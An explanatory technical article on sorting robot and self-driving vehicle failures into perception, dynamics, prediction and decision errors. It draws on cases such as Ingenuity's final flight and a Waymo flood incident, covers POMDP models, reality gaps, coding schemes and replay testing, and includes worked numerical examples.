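# Attributing robot and autonomous vehicle failures to perception errors or dynamics errors

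## How sensing and physical response enter a robot's control loop

Failure attribution in robotics means finding out which part of a robot or self-driving vehicle, or of its surroundings, caused a failure. In these machines, sensors measure the surroundings, software uses the measurements to choose an action, and motors, wheels or rotors carry it out. A perception error is a difference between the true state of the robot or its surroundings and what the system reports from its sensors, including missed objects and reported objects that don't exist. A dynamics error occurs when the robot, or an object it acts on, responds to a command differently from what the controller or simulator assumed. The distinction matters for repairs, because a better camera won't fix a failure caused by worn brakes. It also matters in robust reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where researchers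 try to prove that a trained controller tolerates errors in sensor readings up to a stated size.

### The last flight of Ingenuity

NASA's helicopter Ingenuity had worked on Mars for almost three years when it took off for its 72nd flight on 18 January 2024. It climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and started down after 19 seconds. By 32 seconds it was on the ground and had stopped transmitting. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the most likely explanation. Ingenuity measured its own motion by tracking visible features on the ground with a downward-looking camera, and its engineers had designed the tracker for flat, pebbly terrain. Flight 72 was over steep, nearly featureless sand ripples, and about 20 seconds after take-off the tracker ran out of features. The helicopter came down with a high sideways speed, hit the slope of a ripple,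 and pitched and rolled so abruptly that the loads on its spinning blades exceeded their design limits and all four snapped.

This appears to be a perception error, and the investigators treated it as one. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, named degraded navigation as the root cause, "possibly in combination with high local slopes", as SpaceNews reported from the December 2024 briefing. That attribution is less certain because the same navigation trouble had forced an emergency landing on the previous flight, Flight 71, and the helicopter did not appear to be damaged, even though it landed moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the design value. Slope, blade fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 may explain the different outcome the second time. Grip's team had too little telemetry to determine the order of events around touchdown, and could not rule out that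 the blades broke just before it.

Engineers reading the same record can trace the failure to different causes, depending on what they ask. Asking why the helicopter was moving sideways leads to the camera, while asking why the blades broke on this landing and not on the previous one leads to the slope and the blades.

### Once round the loop

A control loop is the cycle of measuring, deciding and acting that a robot repeats many times a second. On the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, the loop began with readings from an altimeter, a camera and an inertial measurement unit, which measured acceleration 1,600 times a second and rotation rate 3,200 times a second. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) describes how these readings went into a navigation filter of the Kalman type, which blends a running forecast with each new measurement according to the error expected in each.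 The filter estimated the helicopter's state, meaning its position, velocity, attitude and rate of rotation. A further process, the prediction stage, then projected that estimate over the next time steps. In a car, prediction also covers what other road users will do.

After making a prediction, the robot plans an action, such as a descent path, and sends a command to the motors. The physical response depends on the air, the ground and the machine itself, and it changes what the sensors read next. Errors in one part of the loop therefore affect the others. For example, if the robot's estimate shows a sideways drift that isn't there, the controller's correction makes the robot drift.

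According to *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024), the position estimate had drifted in tests by at most 1 metre and the velocity estimate by at most 40 centimetres per second after 200 seconds of flight. The sideways speed at the end of Flight 71 was about six times that maximum velocity drift. If the controller was aiming for little or no sideways motion, most of that speed was error in the velocity estimate.

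A failure can also start at the planning stage. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Because the car detected the water, a simple detection failure is ruled out. It may have misjudged the depth, or it may have judged the depth well enough and driven on anyway, which would be a decision error. The report's field for the cause is blank.

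### The observation model and the transition model

Researchers usually write this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical description of acting in a world that one cannot fully see. Five parts of the version in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) are enough here. The state s is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. The action a is the command. The observation model O(z | s) gives the probability of each sensor reading z when the true state is s. The transition model T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The policy π is the rule that turns what the robot has observed into an action.

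In each pass through the loop, the world is in state s, the sensors produce an observation z according to O, the policy picks an action a, and the world moves to state s′ according to T. The failure belongs to O when a camera loses track of the ground, and to T when blades break under an unexpected load.

The state estimate does not sort so cleanly, because the robot needs both models to compute it. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, give the standard update for a belief b, meaning the probability the robot assigns to each possible state. Leaving out a dependence of the reading on the last action, it is

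b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right forecasts where the last action should have taken the robot. The factor O(z | s′) then raises the weight of the states that would explain the new reading. Suppose a wheeled robot's software assumes that the wheels never slip. On a wet floor, its forecast is wrong, so the reported position can be wrong even if every sensor works to specification. This appears in the log as a perception error, although a bad transition model caused it.

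### Gaps between simulator and reality

Developers train and test many robot policies in simulation, where the simulator supplies its own O and T. The difference between those and the real ones is the reality gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, define its two main parts as averages:

G_dyn = E₍ₛ,ₐ₎ [ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

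G_perc = Eₛ [ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

The first is the dynamics gap and the second is the perception gap. E is the average over the states and actions that occur in the real system. D is a divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. One common choice for D is total variation distance. If a simulated gripper keeps hold of a part 95 times in 100 and the real one 80 times in 100, this distance is 0.15.

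Aljalbout and colleagues leave the choice of D open, and that choice changes the size of the gap. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, gives about 0.09 for the same gripper. If the simulated gripper never drops anything, the divergence is 0.22 with the simulator's distribution first and infinite with the real one first. Two published gap sizes are therefore comparable only if they use the same D with the distributions in the same order. G_dyn is also an average, so a mismatch that the robot meets once in a thousand flights hardly changes it, though that mismatch may be the one that ends the mission. The relative sizes of G_perc and G_dyn therefore don't show what share of failures comes from perception or dynamics.

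The survey's sensing examples include noise that depends on the scene and persists from one moment to the next, whereas simulators often use independent random noise of fixed size. Its dynamics examples include friction, flexing parts, and batteries whose voltage drops under load, so that the motors deliver less torque than the policy expects. The survey classifies motor delays and dead zones separately, as an "actuation gap". *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into observation, action, transition and reward, and discusses system delay mainly under action. Under the definition used here, motor delay is a dynamics error because the robot responds to the command differently from what the controller assumed.

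The performance gap concerns results. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less. Aljalbout and colleagues define

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

for one policy run in both places. Da and colleagues use a similar difference without the absolute value, which keeps the information about where the policy did better.

A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap. Suppose a robot has five moves to stop within 1 centimetre of a mark 1 metre away. Before each move, it measures the remaining distance and commands a move of that length. The wheels deliver the full distance in the simulator but only 80 per cent of it on the real floor. The real robot is 20 centimetres short after one move, 4 centimetres after two and 8 millimetres after three, so it succeeds, as it does in simulation, and the performance gap is zero. Yet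 the simulated and real next positions differ whenever the robot has distance left to cover, so the total variation distance between their distributions is 1, its maximum.

If the robot instead measures the distance once and makes a single move, the same floor leaves it 20 centimetres short, and it fails. If its range sensor also reads 25 per cent too long, the robot commands 1.25 metres, travels 80 per cent of that, and stops on the mark because the two errors cancel. A technician who repairs the sensor will bring the failure back, and might reasonably blame the repair.

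Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a simulator cannot copy reality exactly and does not need to, because a policy can be robust to the differences. They cite work in which models trained to be accurate near high-reward behaviour outperformed models trained to be equally accurate everywhere. In other work they cite, simulator parameters tuned for control performance outperformed the most probable parameters. They also warn that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting a flaw in the simulator, then fail on the robot.

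### The observation adversary and the per-step certificate

Small, well-chosen changes to a neural network's input can change its output completely. This worried people who wanted to put such networks in charge of machines, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, turned the worry into a formal model. An imagined opponent ν sees the true state s and shows the policy a false one, ν(s), from a permitted set. In the usual norm-bounded form,

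‖ν(s) − s‖ₚ ≤ ε,  a ~ π(· | ν(s)),  s′ ~ T(· | s, a)

The norm ‖·‖ₚ measures distance. With p = 2 it is straight-line distance, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change in any single coordinate. The budget ε limits the size of the change. In the last expression, the world still moves from the true s under the ordinary T, so the opponent can mislead the policy without changing the physics. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans a route from a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall. They limit the change because an opponent who could show the policy anything would make the problem trivial, and they suggest bounded measurement error as a natural interpretation of this limit.

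A per-step certificate is a proof that the policy's action at one time step stays acceptable for every observation within ε of the true one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, take "acceptable" to mean "unchanged":

π(s + δ) = π(s) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

For example, suppose a car brakes whenever it measures an obstacle as less than 20 metres away. If the obstacle is actually 15 metres away, the car still brakes if the measurement is off by up to 3 metres.

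Neural networks are not that easy to inspect, so Wu and colleagues first smooth the policy. They add random Gaussian noise of spread σ to the state many times and average the value the network assigns to each action. If q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action cannot change within the radius

r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 2 metres, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.4, the radius is about 1.1 metres. The proof covers the smoothed policy, not the original one. Other methods define acceptability differently. CARRL, as Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, describe it, picks the action whose guaranteed worst-case value across the ε-ball is highest.

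None of this tests the transition model, T. The braking certificate describes only the policy, so it holds on any road, but whether braking at 15 metres is enough depends on T. If the car stops in 12 metres on dry asphalt but needs 18 in the wet, then on a wet road it brakes as certified and still hits the obstacle. The values that CROP and CARRL compare were also learned under a particular T.

Certificates for a whole run use T explicitly. Wu and colleagues also compute a lower bound on total reward, and Li and colleagues extend such bounds to risk-averse objectives. Both assume that each next state is drawn from a fixed transition function. This holds by construction in the Atari games and simulated control tasks where researchers test these methods, because the program itself is the transition function, but it is not guaranteed to hold for a physical robot. The two methods also apply ε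 differently. Wu and colleagues allow the opponent the full ε at every step, while Li and colleagues give it a single budget of ε for the entire run. With p = 2, spreading that budget evenly over 100 steps leaves ε/10 per step.

Kraske and colleagues bound the probabilities in O rather than the size of the change to a reading. They ask how far those probabilities can drift, for instance as a camera loses calibration, before a policy's value falls below a threshold. They also keep T as designed. This choice is deliberate, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly say that a different framework, the robust Markov decision process, is better suited to changes in mass or length.

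Anyone relying on an observation certificate therefore needs to know how real failures divide among sensing, physical response, changed surroundings and decisions. If most failures begin in T, a proof about readings covers only a minority of the risk, however large its ε. They also need to know whether the norm-bounded observation adversary matches any part of those failures, even the clearly perceptual ones. For example, Ingenuity's tracker had too few features to track, and a small shift in each reading may not describe that failure.

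## Setting categories for sensing, dynamics, environment and decision failures

The share of failures attributed to each source depends partly on how the categories are defined. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) ran three driving programs through the same simulated traffic and found 42 mistakes. They classified all 42 as "world model" failures, a category that includes missed objects, wrong positions and wrong forecasts of where other road users will go. By software module, 36 of the mistakes were in perception, four in prediction and two in localization, which determines the vehicle's position.

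A codebook settles such choices by defining each category, with examples, and giving rules for doubtful cases. Researchers should write it before they count any failures, because afterwards they will know which result each rule favours.

### What to write down before counting

A codebook needs a definition of failure. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz used two language models to sort the dive reports of Sentry, an underwater research robot. The models' labels matched fully on 264 of 387 categorizations, and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand. Where the labels differed on whether a dive had failed, GPT-4o had labeled it a failure and Claude Opus 4.7 had labeled it a success with a problem along the way, although the question offered only "success" and "failure". Thierauf and Scheutz counted any departure from the plan as a failure event, which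 gave 192 deployments out of 445. Counting only aborted missions would have given 24, one eighth as many.

Coders also need a rule for how long a perception error must last to be counted. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) point out in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that a detector can miss an obstacle in a single camera frame without doing harm, because the car can brake a little harder afterwards. If the detector keeps missing the obstacle, the car hits it. A coder who logs every bad frame will find far more perception errors than one who logs only runs of bad frames long enough to change the outcome.

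The basic vocabulary also varies between fields. In *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018) define a fault as anything that puts the system into a bad state, an error as that state, and a failure as the resulting departure from correct service. In their example, poor lighting is the fault and a mistake in face recognition is the error. Car engineers would not call poor lighting a fault, since they reserve that word for breakdowns inside the vehicle. *Helping or watching it happen*, a study of people playing a turn-taking game with a robot, uses "error" and "failure" interchangeably because the source of a breakdown is often unclear. That does no harm in a study of people's reactions, but a count of causes has to keep the two terms distinct.

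The codebook should also state what evidence each label requires, and allow "unknown". Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, note that a robot may fail to grasp an object because its arm can't reach, because something hides the object, or because the software has divided the image wrongly. These failures look much the same to an onlooker, so a coder with only a video should write "unknown" more often than one with the robot's logs.

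Finally, two people should code the same sample without conferring. Raw agreement flatters them if one category is very common, so researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

D_observed is the disagreement between the coders, and D_expected is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Alpha is 1 if the coders agree perfectly, and about 0.67 if they disagree on 20 per cent of events when chance would produce disagreement on 60 per cent.

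Repeated wording can also inflate agreement. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) tested whether a language model could reproduce their own labels for disengagements, which are unplanned switches from automated to manual driving. Given 80 earlier examples, the model matched their labels on 95 per cent of the 2023 reports. But many of those reports repeat stock phrases, and the match fell to 78 per cent when each distinct description was counted once, which is a better measure of how clear the categories are.

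### The existing schemes

Khan and colleagues sorted disengagements into six software modules: localization, perception, prediction, planning, control and system, where "system" includes hardware and software trouble. A seventh category covers outside factors such as construction zones and badly behaved road users. These categories contain 38 narrower causes, one of which, "lane detection issue", appears under both localization and perception. The modules roughly follow the control loop, so the scheme is easy to relate to O and T. But a fault that starts in one module may show up in another. Khan and colleagues also warn that most of their labels describe inadequate functions, not root causes, because the companies' descriptions are so thin.

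The car industry's safety standards divide failures differently. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a flipped memory bit or a software deadlock. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where everything works as built but the result is still dangerous. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), these are either insufficiencies of specification (incomplete requirements) or performance insufficiencies (technical limits). They produce dangerous behaviour only under particular circumstances, which the standard calls triggering conditions. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example of an object detector, the specification is insufficient if engineers chose too short a range for the roads where the car will drive, and the performance is insufficient if the detector misses too many obstacles.

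This distinction is useful because many dangerous events involve no broken part, but it doesn't separate sensing from physical response. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) lists three of the standard's examples of performance insufficiency: limited computing power, limited radar range and limited steering capability. Limited radar range belongs to O and limited steering capability to T, while limited computing power can affect almost anything.

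Fu and colleagues work within ISO 21448 but classify wrong outputs instead of causes, since outsiders can't inspect a company's hardware and code. They watched about ten hours of public road-test videos and compared the display inside each car with the road outside. Their list has 16 types of wrong output, from "ghost object" to "unsafe planned trajectory". None of them describes a vehicle responding wrongly to a command, and the display would rarely reveal that kind of error. A count based on this list will therefore include almost no dynamics errors, even if many occurred.

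*RoboFAC* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for robot arms, has the opposite gap. It divides manipulation failures into task planning, motion planning and execution control, with no category for perception. Its "position deviation" means that the gripper went to the wrong place, which either a badly calibrated camera or a loose joint could cause. The omission is understandable because the scheme is intended for robots in which a single network turns camera images and instructions directly into movements, and such a network need not produce a separate estimate of what is in the scene.

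Older robotics schemes start from the machine and its users. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) collected 44 examples from 13 studies of search-and-rescue and military robots and split them into physical failures, which occur inside the robot, and human failures. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) extended this work. The physical branch covers effectors (the parts that move the robot or act on objects), sensors, the control system, power and communications. The human branch covers design failures and interaction failures, such as pressing the wrong button. Honig and Oron-Gilad object that the scheme ignores uncertainty from varying environments and other agents. This affects attribution because Carlson found that engineers had designed and tested chassis and effectors for too narrow a range of conditions. If a robot fails on rough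 ground outside that range, the failure counts only as an effector failure under this scheme.

Honig and Oron-Gilad's own scheme separates technical failures, in hardware or software, from interaction failures, which include breaches of social norms, human errors, and trouble with "environment and other agents". That last category is very broad. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) used it for a household robot that received conflicting orders. One person told it to keep the kitchen counter clear, and then another told it to put the groceries there. The robot sensed everything correctly and its arm worked. The failure came from the conflict between its orders, which neither O nor T describes.

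Mapping these categories onto the mathematical model requires deciding where O ends. In the table, O includes the sensors and the software that turns their readings into a report of the surroundings. The policy includes everything that uses the report to choose a command. T covers the physical response to the command.

| Scheme | Category | Nearest match | Does it map cleanly? |
|---|---|---|---|
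| Software modules | Localization | O | No: the estimate also relies on an assumed T |
| | Perception | O | Yes |
| | Prediction | T, for other road users | No: it is also part of the robot's software |
| | Planning | Policy | No: a sound planner can fail on bad inputs |
| | Control | Policy or T | No: it mixes the command with the response |
| | System | O, T or policy | No: it mixes broken parts, software bugs and late data |
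| | Outside factors | Changed environment | No: it includes other people's conduct |
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Fault | O, T or policy | No: any part can break |
| | Specification insufficiency | O, T or policy | No: requirements cover every part |
| | Performance insufficiency | O, T or policy | No: it covers radar, steering and computing |
| | Triggering condition | Changed environment | No: the design may already allow for the condition |
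| Physical or human | Sensors | O | Yes |
| | Effectors | T | Yes |
| | Control system | Policy or T | No: the name does not separate them |
| | Power, communications | O, T or policy | No: every part depends on them |
| | Human design failure | O, T or policy | No: people design every part |
| | Human interaction failure | None | No: the operator is outside the model |
| Technical or interaction | Hardware | O or T | No: it includes sensors and motors |
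| | Software | O or policy | No: it includes detection and planning |
| | Social norm violation | Policy | No: the robot may not have noticed the person |
| | Human error | None | No: the operator is outside the model |
| | Environment and other agents | Changed environment | No: it includes conflicting orders |

Only the labels "perception", "sensors" and "effectors" correspond directly to the categories used here. Even "planning" does not reliably indicate a decision error. In a trust experiment reported in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had a robot put a triangular puzzle piece in a slot meant for a parallelogram. They called this a planning failure and wrote that such failures typically result from inaccurate perception or a misjudged target. Under the definitions used here, the failure would be a perception error if the robot's view of the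 slot was inaccurate, and a decision error if the robot chose poorly despite an accurate view.

### Why each failure needs two labels

Most of these schemes mix categories for where a problem came from with categories for how it entered the control loop. "Environment change" is the first kind, and means that the deployment setting differs from the one the engineers designed or trained for. "Perception error" and "dynamics error" are the second kind. For example, if a warehouse lays a new floor, reflections from a shiny surface may corrupt the robot's depth camera readings, while a slippery surface may make its wheels spin. A coder who records both failures only as "environment change" omits the information an engineer would need to fix either.

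Putting environment and perception on one list also makes their shares unreliable. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier scheme for disengagements that had one category for perception and another for environmental conditions and other road users. When rain hides a pedestrian from a camera, both categories fit, so one coder can report fewer perception errors than another by assigning more of these cases to the environment.

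The remedy is to record an origin and a route for every failure. The origins are a change in the environment, a fault inside the machine, a design limit (the design falls short in conditions it was meant to handle), and a person's action. The routes are perception, dynamics, prediction and decision, and sometimes two apply. Coders may write "unknown" for either label, and "none" for the route when the robot made no error.

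Existing work partly separates a failure's origin from its route through the system. Thierauf and Scheutz record the cause, condition and effect of each failure separately, but their cause label has only four values. One of these, "hardware", includes both a flooded sensor that stops reporting and an actuator that does not respond to commands, although the first affects sensing and the second affects motion. Czarnecki and Kuwajima come closer to identifying the route by asking whether a condition affects the system's inputs. An obstacle's colour changes the camera image, but road friction does not, even though friction can determine whether a late braking command ends in a crash.

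One reasonable objection is that more labels mean more disagreement, and that some of the 16 combinations of four origins and four routes will hold very few cases. But an analyst can always merge detailed labels later, while splitting coarse ones requires going back to the records. A second reasonable objection, which is harder to answer, is that whether rain is an environment change or exposes a design limit depends on whether the manufacturer designed for rain, so a company can move failures out of the "design limit" column by narrowing its stated operating conditions. Coders should therefore record the condition itself, in this case rain, and mark the origin as unknown when the company hasn't published its operating conditions.

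### Rulings on hard cases

*An occluded car.* A car pulls out from behind a parked lorry, and the robot vehicle detects it as soon as any part of it is visible. This is not a perception error, because O gives zero probability to any reading that shows the car while the lorry hides it. It would be a perception error if the software had reported the hidden area as empty, because that report would be false. If the software marked the area as unknown and the planner still drove too fast, the route is decision. If the car comes into view 20 metres ahead, and the vehicle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 13 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and about 26 metres from 15. If the vehicle was going slowly enough for any hazard it could reasonably expect, and the other driver ran a red light, the route is "none" and the origin is a person's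 action. Older research on human drivers, which Khan and colleagues reproduce, lists "obstructed vision" as a recognition error, so its recognition share can't be compared with a perception share under this ruling.

*A wrong forecast of another driver* gets its own route, prediction. In the POMDP the other driver is part of the state, so the driver's next move belongs to T, whereas engineers treat forecasting as a software module. A separate label lets readers add these cases to whichever side they need. Fu and colleagues describe a clear example in which a car's cameras correctly detected and tracked a pedestrian, but the software failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross. Often it is less clear whether a forecast was wrong. Fu and colleagues list ground truth as the standard for judging a predicted path, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that prediction has no ground truth and should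 reflect the range of plausible futures. The second view makes the better rule, because a forecast that gave a 20 per cent chance to a lane change that then happened may have been a good one. Coders should write "prediction" when the software left out a plausible future or gave it far too little weight. If the software gave the lane change a sensible weight and the planner failed to account for it, that is a decision error. If the forecast started from a wrong measurement of the other car's speed, the route is perception.

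Researchers classify delayed sensor messages differently. Khan and colleagues count sensor delay under "system", Honig and Oron-Gilad count badly timed data as a communication failure, and Ye and colleagues put latency under execution control. Here, a delayed sensor message is a perception error, provided the software treated the old reading as current. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds puts an obstacle 3 metres from its reported position. The delay often originates inside the machine. In simulations, Fu and colleagues found that an overloaded graphics processor could drop a video frame, and the software then missed objects. A delay between the command and the motor is a dynamics error. Both kinds of delay can produce the same swerving, so without timestamps it is unknown which one caused it.

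The coder classifies a drifting position estimate as a perception error. If the logs show that slipping wheels caused the drift, the coder writes "dynamics, then perception", in that order. When a strong current pushes an underwater robot off course and the robot can't hold its line, the error is in the dynamics if its position estimate is correct. If the estimate still places the robot on course, there is also a perception error.

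*An outdated map.* An error in a map takes the perception route, much like a very late sensor message, because a map records what someone's sensors saw earlier. Treating a map as a sensor stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, but the planner still receives a false picture of the road. Khan and colleagues count map discrepancies under localization, and Fu and colleagues put them in the world model. The origin is environment change if road workers moved a lane after the survey, or a person's action if the surveyors drew the lane wrongly. If the cameras reported the new lane correctly but the planner followed the old one, the route is decision instead of perception.

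Rain can cause both a perception error and a dynamics error by shortening the camera's range and lengthening the braking distance. Take the earlier car that stops in 12 metres on a dry road and 18 on a wet one, and suppose its camera detects an obstacle at 25 metres in dry weather and 15 in rain. If the rain affected only the camera, the car would have 15 metres and need 12. If it affected only the brakes, the car would have 25 metres and need 18. It would stop in either case. With both effects, it has 15 metres and needs 18, so it crashes. The coder should write "perception and dynamics" and count such cases in a separate column. Counting the crash in both categories would make the shares add up to more than 100 per cent, and choosing one would hide the fact that fixing either problem would have prevented the crash.

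*A broken actuator link*, such as a snapped rod or a loose cable, has dynamics as its route and a fault inside the machine as its origin. It isn't an environment change, even though T has changed, because the surroundings are the same. If a position sensor is on the motor side of the break, it may show that the joint moved when it didn't, and then the coder adds perception after dynamics.

The name of the part involved can lead a coder to choose the wrong category. On Sentry's 510th dive, a methane sensor mounted outside the hull created so much uneven drag that the robot strayed from its lines at speeds above 0.6 metres per second. This was a dynamics failure, even though the report attributes it to a sensor, because the vehicle no longer moved the way its controller was designed for.

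### Why "control" does not mean unmodeled dynamics

The "control" category in disengagement studies covers more than dynamics errors. Khan and colleagues define control as the ability to "correctly execute and actuate the driving plan", which covers both the software that computes the steering command and the machinery that carries it out. They include in it problems with lane keeping, manoeuvres, braking, speed, acceleration and steering, and cases where the vehicle left the conditions it was designed for.

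When a safety driver reports that a car drifted to the right in its lane, the lane detector may have put the line in the wrong place, or the planner may have chosen a path too close to the edge. The controller may have corrected too weakly. Thierauf and Scheutz would call that a software failure, since a badly tuned controller can perform poorly on a machine that behaves as its designers expected. The steering may also have responded less than it should have. Only this last fault is a dynamics error, and the driver's short note is rarely enough to rule out the others.

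The label also depends on who writes the description. The share of distinct descriptions that cited control rose from 11 per cent in 2022 to 28 per cent in 2023, largely because a new entrant, Bosch, supplied almost half of the 2023 descriptions and cited control in most of its own. The rise is therefore not evidence that cars in general had become harder to model.

To establish a dynamics error, an investigator needs three things: the command, the measured response, and the response that the controller's model predicted. For a car that follows its front wheels without slipping, the predicted rate of turn is

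ω = v · tan(δ) / L

where v is the speed, δ is the steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. At 15 metres per second, with a commanded angle of 2 degrees and axles 3 metres apart, the car should turn at about 10 degrees per second. If reliable sensors show it turning at 6, the vehicle has not responded as the model assumed, and "dynamics" is justified. If they show 10, the steering did its job and the investigator should look at the lane detector, the planner and the controller's settings. Where the record contains no commands, a "control" label should go into the codebook as "route unknown".

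## Choosing a rule for the cause and testing it by replay

Several errors often precede one failure, so coders need a rule for choosing which one to call the cause. They can choose the earliest error, as some robot studies do. They can also choose the earliest error from which the robot never recovered, or the last error before the failure. With a counterfactual rule, they instead check, for each component, whether the failure would still have happened if that component had worked correctly.

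### Four rules applied to one crash

Take an invented crash in which a car drives through rain at 15 metres per second towards a stalled van. Four things go wrong, in this order:

- The software forecasts, with near certainty, that a pedestrian will step into the road. The pedestrian stays on the pavement, and the car slows briefly and then returns to its old speed.
- The car detects the van 60 metres away, and from then on reports it 2 metres farther away than it is.
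- The planner should start braking at a reported distance of 25 metres, but waits until 15.
- The wet brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second squared, while the planner assumed 6.

The car starts braking 13 metres from the van, needs 22.5 metres to stop, and hits it at almost 10 metres per second.

| Rule | Error named as the cause | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest error | Forecast about the pedestrian | Prediction |
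| Earliest error never recovered from | Distance to the van | Perception |
| Last error before the failure | Weak braking | Dynamics |
| Counterfactual | Late start of braking | Decision |

The counterfactual answer comes from correcting one error at a time. With the right distance, the car has 15 metres and needs 22.5 to stop. With the expected brakes, it has 13 metres and needs about 19. With the planner corrected, it has 23 metres and needs 22.5, so it stops half a metre short of the van. Correcting the forecast about the pedestrian changes nothing.

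The choice of rule can bias a whole set of failure counts. Each pass through the control loop starts with sensing and ends with physical response, so rules that select early errors tend to favour perception, and the last-error rule tends to favour dynamics. Results under the earliest-error rule also depend on the coder, because a more careful coder will find an earlier error.

The counterfactual rule comes closest to giving an engineer the information needed before a repair, but its result depends on what "correct" means. Suppose the replacement planner starts braking at 20 metres, which is enough according to its own model of the brakes. The car would actually have 18 metres and need 22.5, so it would still crash. No single correction would now prevent the crash, so the rule would identify no cause.

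One solution is to look for sets of causes. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) distinguish sets that are enough to reproduce a failure from sets that must be removed to avoid it. In their example, a simulated car crashes on a track with several obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't change the outcome, because obstacle 1 has the same effect, but removing both does. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) measures how much each object affects a learned planner by removing objects from a simulated scene one at a time, and would therefore miss such a pair. Yaacov and colleagues also count the outcome as changed if the car hits a different obstacle, so removing a "necessary" set doesn't guarantee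 a safe drive.

### Replaying commands and sensor data

Command replay tests the transition model T. Engineers log the commands and starting state from a run on the real robot, then send the same commands, with the same timing, to a simulated robot that starts in the same state. The policy controls neither robot, so a camera error can't alter the commands. The engineers compare the two motions, preferably measuring the real one with an external system such as motion-capture cameras, because the robot's own position estimate may contain a perception error. They also repeat the commands on the real robot to learn how much its runs vary.

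Suppose a cart receives commands to drive at 1 metre per second for two seconds. The simulated cart travels 2 metres, and the real one travels 1.68, 1.70 and 1.72 metres in three runs. The real runs fall about 30 centimetres short of the simulation but differ from each other by at most 4, so the simulator has the wrong transition model for this cart on this floor.

This works best on slow, stable machines. A drone that repeats old commands can't correct for a gust and soon drifts or tips over. Engineers can replay short stretches instead and reset the simulator to the measured state at the start of each.

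A dynamics gap also does not necessarily cause a failure. The slipping robot in the earlier example still stopped on its mark. To test whether a gap leads to failure, engineers put the measured response into the simulator, let the policy choose its own commands again, and see whether the failure appears.

To find a perception error, investigators replay the recorded sensor data through the perception software and compare its output with hand-corrected labels. They then run the planner on both. If the planner brakes with the corrected labels but keeps driving with the original output, the perception error changed the action.

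Many perception errors don't. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, work out which ones do for a planner that picks the action with the highest expected utility. Let Δμ be the perceived probability distribution minus the true one, and let ΔU be the utility of the truly best action minus that of an alternative. The part of the error that affects the choice between them is its projection onto ΔU:

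Δμ∥ = ( ⟨Δμ, ΔU⟩ / ‖ΔU‖² ) · ΔU

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two functions at every possible state and adding up the results. In Li and Yang's example, a cone stands 2 to 3 metres left of the car's centre line, but the software places it 0 to 1 metre left. The penalty is 10 for hitting the cone and 5 for a hard stop. The car brakes when it should drive on. One third of the squared error lies along ΔU, and the rest has no effect on the choice.

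If the software had instead placed the cone 2 to 3 metres to the right, the error would have been larger, but the projection would have been zero and the car would have driven on correctly. The size of a perception error is therefore a poor guide to whether it caused a failure.

Sensor replay is useful only for a short time, until the corrected planner's actions differ from the recorded ones. Once the planner brakes, for example, the recorded images no longer match the car's position. Testing beyond the first changed action requires a simulator that can produce new sensor readings or supply the true state directly.

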